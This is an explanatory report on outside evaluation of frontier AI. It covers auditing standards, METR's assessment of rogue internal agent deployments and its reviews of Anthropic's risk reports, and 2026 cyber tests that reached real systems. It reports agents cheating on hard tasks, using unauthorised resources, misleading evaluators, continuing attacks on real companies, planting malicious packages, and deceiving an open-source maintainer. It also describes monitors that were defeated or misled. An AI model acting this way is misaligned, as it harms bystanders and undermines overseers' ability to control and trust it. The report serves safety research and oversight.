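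An evaluator with AL1 access could show that a model answers dangerous biology questions badly even with its filters off, but that result would not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or is failing to show it. With AL2 access, the evaluator could train the model on biology material to see whether the ability appeared, and could read the probabilities behind each answer. A wrong answer is much less reassuring if the model gave the right one a 45% chance. With AL3 access, the evaluator could search the activations for patterns associated with deliberate underperformance.

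*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of what users might type. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for detecting risks that API tests cannot find.

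Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model, so it is reasonable to expect that it would be useful there, but this has not yet been shown.

Deeper access also exposes more about a model, since a skilled evaluator can work out parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Tlaie and Farrell list threats to remote testing that range from an accidentally published access key to espionage by a foreign state. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but think legal and geopolitical obstacles make this difficult without an international agreement.

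Brundage and colleagues thought the most promising protection for remote testing was secure hardware that hides data even from the people who run the machine, but they did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues said the trials involved only small models that were not in commercial use.

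Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies could already offer AL2, because evaluators can use it through an API while the weights stay on the companies' servers. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, expects tighter security to make outside access harder.

Giving evaluators one kind of access does not necessarily make up for withholding another. A complete copy of the training data may not reveal a backdoor that an evaluator could find by inspecting the model's internals, and a large set of documents is of little use to an evaluator who has only four days to read it.

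### AEF-1 and its minimum conditions

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the property in question. If customers can retrain a model, for example, the Forum recommends that evaluators be able to retrain it too. Where relevant, evaluators should also receive the instructions built into the product, information about training, the company's own test results and its list of known weaknesses.

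Other conditions protect the evaluator's independence. Brundage and colleagues report that under AEF-1, evaluators choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure. Their payment cannot depend on the results, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

AEF-1 also covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication. OpenAI's own list of disclosures omits some of these. But AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for how evaluators work and doesn't measure how much their conclusions prove. An evaluation could meet every condition and still provide only the limited assurance of AAL-1.

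### Who pays the reviewers

Financial auditors have shown that outsiders can review a company's secrets professionally, but also that a client's money can affect their judgement. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below those levels, since even six equal clients would each provide about 17% of its fees.

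METR avoids this problem by taking no payment from developers. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Most of its income comes from philanthropy, and a small part comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. But METR still needs developers to give it access, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back.

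The January proposal would allow both nonprofit and for-profit auditors. For-profit firms could help the field grow faster than donations would allow, but they may also want to sell other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues would require a strict boundary between audits and those services, so Apollo Research would have to keep its audits separate from its monitoring product.

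The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the audited company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. The proposal does not ban all shareholders because so many experts own shares in AI companies that a ban might leave too few people to do the work. It would also require a waiting period before anyone moved between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction.

OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on findings removes the most direct incentive for leniency, but an auditor who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to be gentle. Developers could instead pay jointly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common AI Assessment Fund, for which the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Companies would then no longer pay their own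 auditors directly. But the Forum represents the developers, so someone outside the industry would need to choose the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways to pay for audits. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

### Whether the plan can work

An audit of this kind needs people who understand AI testing, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and few organisations employ all of them. Brundage and colleagues say that a lead auditor can bring in specialists, and that large accounting or consulting firms could work with small testing groups. They also see universities as a source of people with many of the technical skills.

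The proposal calls for a formal accreditation system to maintain quality as the field grows. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warns that very strict credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators. The proposal partly addresses this risk by letting people without accreditation do limited technical work.

Lawsuits could also discourage auditors from taking the riskiest jobs. A small firm that published an honest but damaging report could be sued by a far richer company. The proposal includes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as victims of an AI system can still hold someone responsible.

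More auditors would not fix weak measurements. Open Philanthropy argues that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. UK AISI reports that attendees at a discussion of evaluation said tests do not always measure risk, for example when they record a score on a public benchmark.

Access can be of little help when an evaluator lacks suitable tasks. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive, and fuller access to OpenAI's records would not have given METR the long tasks it lacked.

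Brundage and colleagues accept that the field has no agreed and sufficiently detailed criteria for an audit. They propose keeping the goals of an audit stable while methods change, and having auditors write down their questions and criteria before seeing any results. Writing these down first would make a weak test harder to hide but would not improve the test itself. They also expected it to be at least a few months before AI systems could carry out very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit, and that minimum period has now passed.

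A weak audit could be worse than none if people trust it too much. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap" because the public believes an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. A more serious example is the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which the authors connect to excessive self-certification and commercial pressure.

The proposal's main safeguard is to print the assurance level on every report, so that readers know what the auditor took on trust. Calling AAL-1 an audit may still mislead people, since the authors concede that it would not qualify as one under the standards of some other fields.

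The proposal also calls for a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw the credentials of bad ones. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and other accounting scandals. An AI version with real powers would need new laws, which could take years. Until then, the proposal relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

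A $600,000 audit is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could be a noticeable one for a young competitor. The proposal applies only to frontier developers, which exempts most companies that build products on someone else's model but not small companies at the frontier.

Brundage and colleagues hope automation will lower some costs, and they consider the cheaper levels suitable where mistakes would do less damage. They still want every frontier developer to take part, because one company's failure can hurt the others. After China's 2008 contaminated milk scandal, distrust spread across companies, and the authors note that such distrust can last for years.

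Auditors also need a standard to judge a company against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a company have some kind of safety policy. An auditor could therefore confirm, with high assurance, that a company had followed a weak policy. One suggestion is for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. The authors do not commit to this or any other approach. They do reject giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, which they think would leave almost everyone worse off.

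## METR's Frontier Risk Report: reviewing models used inside companies

The audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed would cover models that only a company's own staff can use. METR had been drawing attention to such models since January 2025, when it argued that tests timed to a model's release come too late for some dangers. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic, for example, made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

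Testing the model earlier would solve only part of the problem, because the harm an agent can do also depends on its surroundings. Suppose two companies give the same model to their programmers. One lets it start jobs on any machine the programmer can use, and nobody reads the logs. The other confines it to a few machines and has a second person approve anything unusual. Testing the model alone would produce the same result for both companies. Rob Wiblin makes this point in *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an 80,000 Hours video essay. He adds that companies could once dismiss the danger because models were too unreliable to act on their own, but that this argument is now weaker.

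### Four companies in February and March 2026

METR's first exercise of this kind therefore assessed companies rather than individual models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR designed a process it could repeat periodically, whatever the companies released in the meantime.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR published the Frontier Risk Report in May.

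The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had needed OpenAI's approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and, after they commented, made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. The companies still controlled the release of their own information, which limited the evidence METR could publish for its conclusions.

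### Means, motive and opportunity

METR studied the danger of a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might start a second copy of itself on a company machine and leave it running without the programmer's knowledge. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

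METR studied means using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents did best where they could easily check their progress. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

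The models were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four attempts when given $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. In another test, Anthropic's best internal models had to distinguish 16 effective plans for defeating the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and they scored close to chance.

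To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, the companies' private accounts and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and what it had done to hide this. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits when a task was hard. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was difficult enough. 80,000 Hours describes another case, in which Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model through a particular account. The account had run out of credit, so Opus found someone offering a free model online and used that. Wiblin thinks such shortages are the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment, since extra computing power would help it finish its task.

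This motive is much more limited than a desire for power. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It also gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so its finding depends mainly on what agents did while trying to complete their work. Companies report far less cheating in their system cards than METR found, which Wiblin attributes to some of METR's tasks being unusually hard.

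On opportunity, METR found that the most capable model at each company could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It based this on information about the models' architecture and on their performance when they had to answer without reasoning first. A monitor that reads the chain of thought therefore has a good chance of detecting a complicated plan. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. METR's on-site exercise at Anthropic showed that a skilled person could defeat some of them.

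Part of this evidence is the companies' own statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If a company's statement were wrong, innocent-looking reasoning would be weaker evidence of an innocent agent, and METR's confidence in monitoring at that company would be too high.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running while the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down. Wiblin leaves out "plausibly" when he summarises this finding, so his version sounds more certain than METR's.

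The reassuring part of the conclusion depends heavily on the agents being poor at strategy and stealth, and developers are trying hard to make their models better strategists. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A company could not safely apply a conclusion about its March models to its November models, and would have trouble working out how much had changed.

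### How much the stated limits matter

METR writes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, so the exit option does little to undermine METR's findings about them. But it makes generalising to other developers riskier, because readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left. The option may also have affected the report's tone, since a company that took offence could have withdrawn its evidence.

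METR also let companies redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and set a relatively high bar for contesting their choices. It mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. METR wrote that, apart from the cases it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

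Any further evidence of misbehaviour or poor monitoring in the omitted material would only strengthen the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. An unpublished weakness in a company's defences, however, might count against the finding that agents could not make these deployments robust. METR had seen the redacted material when it made that judgement, so the main problem is that outsiders cannot check whether METR weighed it correctly.

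METR also tried to avoid obvious comparisons between the companies. This hardly affects a conclusion about all four together, but it makes the report less useful to anyone deciding something about one of them. Safeguards can differ a good deal between companies. 80,000 Hours reports that access to model weights at Anthropic or OpenAI requires two people's approval. In May 2026 Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of none at Meta. A board member or regulator would want to know about such differences, and a company with weaker safeguards than the others has less reason to improve them if the public cannot tell.

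METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with developers influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. In these reviews, the company makes the argument and METR judges whether the evidence supports it. This can take much less work than a fresh investigation, but the company chooses the questions and much of the evidence.

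METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, dated 28 October 2025, covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version left out.

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again saw an unredacted version and found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. METR had also measured the model's time horizon itself and had preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations, so it did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's evidence.

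Anthropic changed this report during the review. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February, then a second version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews on 12 March and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version. The sequence suggests, but does not prove, that METR's comments led to the revision.

METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, which leaves open whether the risk was low.

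METR objected that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, as well as its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

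METR later updated this review but recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

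Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets a new threshold for the automation of AI research and changes how the company handles redaction and review. These changes followed METR's criticism but may have had other causes. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). It did so partly because of how its Mythos 5 model behaved in controlled tests. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival in an experiment where several agents competed for resources.

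METR reviewed two sections of the August report under very different conditions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

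To review the section on automated research, METR had the private report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

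Ajeya Cotra, who led the spring exercise with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After reading her colleagues' work and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. This was her own view, not a formal METR finding.

### August to October 2026: one company in depth

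After the spring exercise, METR tentatively planned to run a similar one late in the year. It now lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. The assessment it published for those months covers only Anthropic, so it gives no new evidence about Google, Meta or OpenAI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also has a narrower subject. METR recommends that assessments of loss of control examine a developer's internal incidents, including whether training might suppress evidence of worse misalignment; whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected; and how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. The Anthropic assessment concentrates on the last of these, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves a company less time to notice new dangers and prepare for them.

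METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It received data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

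The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

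Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos. Reviewers who wait for a release can therefore underestimate a company's progress as well as miss dangers inside it.

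METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers still mostly used the models as assistants, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. This supports METR's objection from May that AI can speed up research considerably while people still do much of it.

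The company's staff gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. For example, a researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

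METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this forecast because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can do little to check the forecast because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Another expert might reasonably have reached a different conclusion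 from it, so these redactions weaken the public case more than those in the spring report do.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had complete independence in forming them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying.

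That is a serious reason to keep some details from the public, but it does not explain why METR should be the only outsider to see them. A second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality terms could check METR's interpretation without revealing anything to competitors. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood relative to the thresholds in its safety policy.

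## Cyber tests of 2026 that reached real systems

The agents in METR's risk report worked inside the companies that built them. In 2026, agents also attacked people and organisations with no connection to those companies, during tests meant to measure how dangerous the agents were. Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed several such cases from July to September. These cases are separate from the July attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI's disclosure of that attack led Anthropic to search its own records.

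All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, a company that specialises in testing models' hacking abilities, supplied the test environment for every test except the British one.

| Models | Who ran the test | Intended boundary | Who noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, in an environment from Irregular | Simulated network, no internet | Anthropic, in August | 9 September, about eight months after the test |
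| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Anthropic, in environments from Irregular | Simulated network, no internet | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July, three to four months after the earliest test |
| An OpenAI model | Irregular | Simulated network, no internet | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August; OpenAI gave no date for the test |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Simulated networks, with internet access for downloading tools | UK AISI's security team, on 28 July | 4 August, ten days after the behaviour began |

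### Tests that should have been offline

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

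Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its effects. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model continued even after its reasoning eventually identified the company as real.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

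Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it started looking, found the three cases by the next day, and sent notices to Irregular and the three organisations three days later.

In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth case that its search had missed, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. The company found it while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation it had requested from METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The scan found the four known cases again and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the method works, but only on cases like those Anthropic already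 knew about.

OpenAI's case with Irregular closely resembled the Opus 4.7 case. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had told the model it was offline, but a fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model broke into the real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. When OpenAI wrote its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to the test environment.

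Irregular also told other developers about related incidents in the same environment. A few specialist firms test models for several companies, so one firm's mistake can affect many tests. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) lists Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) includes Meta's Muse Spark among the models whose incidents exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

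### The British test with the internet on

UK AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet because it wanted agents to have what a capable human attacker would have, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

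The agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI says the prompt named these networks and listed several systems as off limits. But UK AISI had not told the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet connection.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

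These numbers are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

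UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The team discovered the problem much faster than in the Irregular cases, but it did so through general network security. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents' actions, which could have stopped them sooner.

The institute had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, so agents had reason to believe no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. This explains only part of what happened, because some agents overstepped even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

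### Whether the models or the testers were at fault

In July, Anthropic said its three cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about where they were. In September it withdrew much of this defence, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its main evidence was what Claude had written.

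Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had originally decided to stop, but it continued the attack in most of its reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task and had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

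The British incident was a separate test of this explanation. UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of it on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The Indian Express reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute's researchers repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person outside the test. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Kumari, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

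A weakness of these experiments is that the recreated situations really were simulations, so a model that described its targets as simulated was right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying its results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incidents support this advice, because the models involved gave the same justification while attacking real people.

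The testers' mistakes matter whichever explanation is right. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as planned. Testers have to assume that a model may not recognise where the exercise ends, or may not stop there. AISI (2026) wrote in its October post that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

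### Why a stronger test needs stronger containment

As with biological knowledge, fully measuring hacking ability requires a version of the model without the filters that block it. But those filters also protect people outside the test. If a customer's agent tries to attack a website, a filter should block the attempt. If a tester's agent does the same with the filters off, only its training and the isolation of the test environment can stop it. Anthropic's models still had their safety training, which did not prevent the attacks. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

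Internet access poses a similar problem. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a model tested offline may appear less capable than it would be in their hands. UK AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Test designers give their fictional companies lifelike websites and documents because a crude imitation would measure skill poorly. But this realism also gives an agent that has learned to expect convincing fakes less reason to stop when it meets a real company. Anthropic acknowledged that a realistic-looking target would not, on its own, show a model that it had left the simulation.

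The other remedy is to watch the agents closely. Each run in Anthropic's four cases involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another set of monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. METR's spring report had relied partly on readable reasoning to detect complicated plans, but Mythos 5's reasoning was misleading even though it was readable.

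### The halt and the new rules

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July discovery and briefly stopped internal ones too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some of its riskier training on these models for several weeks. Reuters reported that external testing had resumed by 31 August, after a pause that Anthropic publicly described as lasting "several weeks". Pausing was a sensible precaution, but during those weeks outsiders could not check the hacking abilities of models Anthropic was preparing to release.

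Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- no internet access by default, with a check of the configuration before every evaluation
- a supervised trial in which the model looks for weaknesses in the test environment before the real evaluation starts
- confirmation that the task has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other routes
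- a prompt that states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network
- live monitoring that alerts a person and ends any run that goes out of scope

The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because an instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and in the Irregular tests it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as fictional.

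If an evaluator needs the internet for a test, Anthropic will work with it to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. This is reasonable for a company whose model could hurt strangers, but it also gives the developer a say in how outsiders design their tests, whereas the AEF-1 standard leaves the choice of methods to the evaluator. A developer could cite safety to refuse a test it expected its model to do badly on, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the safety concern was real.

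OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, covering how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, considers requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and hears about incidents. Irregular was writing a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI intended to contribute to it.

UK AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It could then resume most of its testing, though some security work remained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

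METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four cases gives it much more time and access than evaluators of a new model usually get. The initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. UK AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review its own incident.

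### Keeping reviewers' access and data secure

When developers restrict access because they fear theft or leaks, evaluators lack what they need to do good work. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a task force to look for a solution. The task force's report is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

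The report draws on 39 experts and three online workshops in late 2025. Workshop participants included evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Google supported the project. The report covers only closed models and leaves out access by government regulators.

Hurel and colleagues divide the risks into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
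- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists when it should have ended

They compare these with six types of access, ranging from sending a model questions to working with its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. They suggest how severe the risk is for each combination.

The protections are meant to match the level of access. For example, if an evaluator needed to question one checkpoint for ten days, the developer would issue a key that works only for that checkpoint and expires on the tenth day. This follows principles the report adopts, such as giving people the least access they need and limiting its duration. An evaluator who needed to inspect the model's internals would face stricter controls. The report assigns each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both, so that neither can assume the other has dealt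 with it.

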